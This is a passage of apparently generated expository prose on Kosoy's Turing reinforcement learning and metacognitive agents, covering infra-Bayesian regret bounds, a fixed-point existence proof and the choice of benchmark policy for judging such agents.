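Kosoy called Turing reinforcement learning "half-baked" when she proposed it. By 2026 she had added definitions, sketches of agents and a list of open problems, but there seems to be no published algorithm with a proof that it learns about programs and the world together in feasible time. The theory of credal sets, on which metacognitive agents depend, is further along. It has regret bounds, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compares its agents with classical ones. But *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* had earlier called the general guarantees "pretty weak", though it said the theory might be getting closer to the question.

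One of the newer definitions, by Kosoy, concerns metacognitive agents, which improve how they learn. Logical induction always searches for prices in the same way, but a metacognitive agent could discover that some program gives good odds on the outputs of other programs. The definition requires the agent to use such odds in its later learning once it has found that they are good. The odds may also concern the hypothesis that recommends them. Kosoy shows that a consistent interpretation exists by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does. She hasn't given an algorithm that meets the definition.

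Kosoy compares a metacognitive agent with the best policy that also has to run programs to find out what they output. By this standard, the agent may take a few weeks to fill in its list, but it can't keep guessing for years without using its computer. Comparing it with an agent that knew the output of every program would be too strict. Such an agent would answer the machine correctly as soon as it had identified P₁, but no computer can match it in general. A standard that treated P₁'s outputs as unknown and ignored the option of running it would be too lenient, because an agent that tossed a coin every morning would meet it.
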